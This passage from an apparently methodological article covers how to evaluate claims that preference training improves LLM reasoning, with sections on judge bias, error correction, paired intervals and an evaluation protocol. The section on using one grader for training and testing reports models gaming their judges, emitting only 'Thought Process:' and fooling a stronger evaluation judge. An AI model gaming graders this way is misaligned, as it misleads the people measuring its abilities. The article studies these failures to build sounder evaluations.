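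People have similar biases. *The Inadequacy of Automatic Evaluation Metrics in Question Answering* (Junqueira and Moreira, 2026) asked four models for one short sentence. Sabiá-3 often wrote more, and the human raters gave it higher scores. Agreement between raters was low to moderate (kappas of 0.13 to 0.50). Expert graders therefore need instructions that separate correctness from clarity and completeness, and they shouldn't know which model wrote an answer or whether it came from before or after training.

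Several precautions reduce these biases:

- Grade each answer separately against the reference where possible, which removes the effect of order. For direct comparisons, show each pair in both orders and count inconsistent verdicts as ties.
- Remove headings, bold type and boxes before grading, as long as this doesn't damage the mathematics.
- Ask for a verdict on correctness before any comment on presentation, and don't combine the two into one score.
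- Report length-matched results alongside the full ones.
- Give the judge some solutions in two layouts, some with padding and some with a single planted error, and report how its verdicts change.

Soumik tested a combination of judging answers in both orders, using a rubric and analyzing the answers step by step. Agreement with human preferences rose by 11.5 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the gains for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o were small enough to be due to chance.

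### Using one grader for training and testing

A judge that works well on ordinary answers can fail on a model trained to score well with it. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, the judge tended to accept answers that contained only an opening phrase typical of reasoning. After training, 94 per cent of the model's outputs consisted of "Thought Process:". In another experiment, researchers trained a model with GRPO against a reward model that scored individual steps. When they rephrased the trained model's answers, 43 per cent of the gain in reward disappeared, which means much of it had come from wording.

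This is metric interference with a more capable metric, and using a different judge only partly solves it. According to the same survey, judges' errors are so strongly correlated that nine leading judges provide about as much information as two independent votes. In one study, models trained against a reasoning judge also learned to fool the stronger judge reserved for evaluation. The final evaluation should therefore include a different kind of check, such as an answer checker or human experts. The model that labelled the preference pairs shouldn't be the main judge, even if no reward model was involved.

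A useful test of a judge model is whether it accepts answers with no solution in them, such as an empty answer, a lone colon or a confident introduction with nothing after it. On average, Llama 3 70B wrongly accepted such answers 81 per cent of the time, and GPT-4o did so 15 per cent of the time.

### Correcting a judge with human labels

Human labels on a random sample make it possible to estimate a judge's errors and correct for them. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula that follows from the earlier equation for a metric's reported accuracy. If the judge accepts a share *s* of correct answers and a share *f* of wrong ones, and reports an accuracy of *m*, the true accuracy is

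$$a = \frac{m-f}{s-f}$$

Suppose *s* is 0.9 and *f* is 0.3. A model that solves 21 per cent of problems gets a reported score of 43 per cent, and one that solves 38 per cent gets 53 per cent, so a gain of 17 points is reported as 10.

Now suppose that training changes only the style, so that the model still solves 21 per cent but the judge accepts 40 per cent of its wrong answers. The reported score rises from 43 to about 50 per cent. Correcting this score with the old value of *f* gives an accuracy of 34 per cent, while using the new value gives the true 21 per cent. Researchers therefore need human labels for answers from both the original and the trained model, and must estimate the judge's error rates separately for each.

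The correction adds uncertainty, so using a poor judge can be worse than using none. With the error rates in the first example and a true accuracy of 33 per cent, 100 labelled correct answers and 100 labelled wrong ones leave an interval of about ±11 points, however many more answers the judge grades. Having people grade 200 random answers, without a judge, would give about ±6.5 points. A judge that is right 95 per cent of the time on both kinds of answer would reduce the ±11 points to about ±4.

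Prediction-powered inference combines human scores with an LLM judge's scores. In its basic form, it takes the judge's average score on all the answers and adds the average difference (human minus judge) on the answers that people also scored. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, adapted nine common statistical tests to this method. By Arawjo's rule of thumb, the judge is worth using if the square of its correlation with human scores is at least 0.4, and too poor to use if that figure is below 0.2. At 0.4, the judge adds about as much information as 50 per cent more human labels.

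Many studies instead report that the judge agrees well with people, then run ordinary tests on its raw scores. In Arawjo's simulations, this produced too many false findings. For several measures of agreement on rating scales, the risk was highest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers usually consider excellent. This is probably because when a judge has little random error, even a slight preference for one model's style looks statistically significant. For right-or-wrong grades, better agreement reduced the risk but didn't remove it.

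### How many problems are enough?

Mistral gained 17 correct answers out of 100 in the physics study, with an unpaired 95 per cent interval of about ±12 points. A paired comparison instead counts the problems that changed from wrong to right (*b*) and from right to wrong (*c*). Problems with the same result both times are not evidence that either version is better.

For right-or-wrong grades on fewer than 100 problems, Arawjo recommends the Bonett–Price interval. With *n* problems, it is

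$$p_b - p_c \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_b+p_c-(p_b-p_c)^2}{n+2}}, \qquad p_b=\frac{b+1}{n+2},\quad p_c=\frac{c+1}{n+2}$$

The published totals don't reveal *b* and *c*, but all of the following would produce the same gain of 17:

| Wrong to right | Right to wrong | 95% interval for the gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 0 | 9 to 24 |
| 19 | 2 | 8 to 25 |
| 27 | 10 | 5 to 28 |
| 30 | 13 | 4 to 29 |

The last row is roughly what we would expect if the two versions' results were unrelated. Publishing the result for each problem takes little effort and can make the interval much narrower.

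Miller (2024) gives general methods for this kind of analysis in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, but these methods rely on approximations that suit large benchmarks. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) shows that the usual intervals are too narrow for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred problems, and recommends a Bayesian paired method. Arawjo finds the Bonett–Price interval more reliable in the worst cases, and advises against bootstrap intervals, which resample the data, for fewer than 100 problems.

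Detecting small gains requires far more problems. If training changes the result on 15 per cent of problems, an evaluation needs about 460 problems for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true gain of 5 points, and about 2,900 for a gain of 2 points.

Sampling several answers per problem also helps, because a model may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates this noise from the noise due to the choice of problems. On HumanEval's 164 problems, an unpaired comparison of two typical models can detect a difference no smaller than about 11 points. Pairing reduces this minimum to 8 points, or to between 2 and 4 when each model's results are averaged over many answers. However, more answers can't make up for an unrepresentative set of problems.

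Variants of one problem don't count as separate problems either. If a test has 100 problems in families of five variants, and the changes in results within a family have a correlation of 0.5, the test provides about as much information as 33 independent problems. The analysis should resample or average whole families. Grayzel did this as a check because the 200 proofs came from only 30 problems.

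All these intervals describe one trained model. Another run of the same training, with different random choices, may turn out differently. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, training against a judge collapsed in 5 of 10 runs, so a single run could have shown either success or failure. A claim about a training method therefore needs several runs.

### A protocol for claims about reasoning

For a paper that claims preference training improved reasoning, the following would be a reasonable standard:

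1. Before training, choose one main measure of correctness and one of reasoning validity, and the smallest gain that would matter. Treat all other scores as secondary.
2. Use about 500 or more test problems, with every variant of a problem on the same side of the split between training and test. Include some written after the model's training data ends.
3. Compare the model immediately before preference training with at least three separately trained versions. Add a control for style and, where reinforcement learning is involved, one with random rewards.
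4. Generate several answers per problem with the same prompt, sampling settings and length limit. Count unfinished answers as failures, but report how many there were.
5. Check final answers by rule, then send rejections to a judge that sees the reference. Publish the checker's version, settings and tolerances, and have people grade a random sample of accepted and rejected answers from each model.
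6. For at least 100 random problems, give two blinded experts one solution from before training and one from after, in random order and without identifying formatting. Ask whether each contains a fatal error, and let a third expert settle disagreements.
7. Report the share of all these solutions that have both a right answer and no fatal error. Looking only at solutions with right answers would compare different problems before and after training.
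8. If a judge extends the step grading to more solutions, use one that had no part in training, and correct its scores separately for each model.
9. Give paired intervals for every main result, and publish the answers and grades for each problem.

The expert grading takes the most time. Two experts who each read 200 solutions, at ten minutes per solution, would need about 67 hours in total. Researchers who can't do this can still make a well-supported claim about final answers, as long as they don't describe the result as better reasoning.

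### What overlap is still useful for

Overlap metrics are fast and give the same result every time, which makes them useful as alarms. When developers change the software that runs a model but not the model itself, its answers should stay much the same. A sudden drop in overlap with its earlier answers may mean that the new software cuts answers short, uses the wrong prompt or makes the model reply in another language. Someone then has to read the answers to find the fault. A small but serious error could also appear without causing a drop.

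Overlap metrics can also detect copying if researchers compare the model's answers with the training solutions. Long unbroken matches are more informative here than an average score, so researchers could count the answers that share a run of, say, 20 tokens with any training solution, excluding the problem statement and standard phrases. A large increase after training would suggest recall, especially if the copied passages contain numbers from a different version of the problem.

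Finally, overlap can measure how far a model has moved towards the style of its references. The comparison is clearest on problems that the model solved both before and after training. Reporting the change in overlap on these problems next to the change in accuracy would let readers see how much the answers' appearance had changed.
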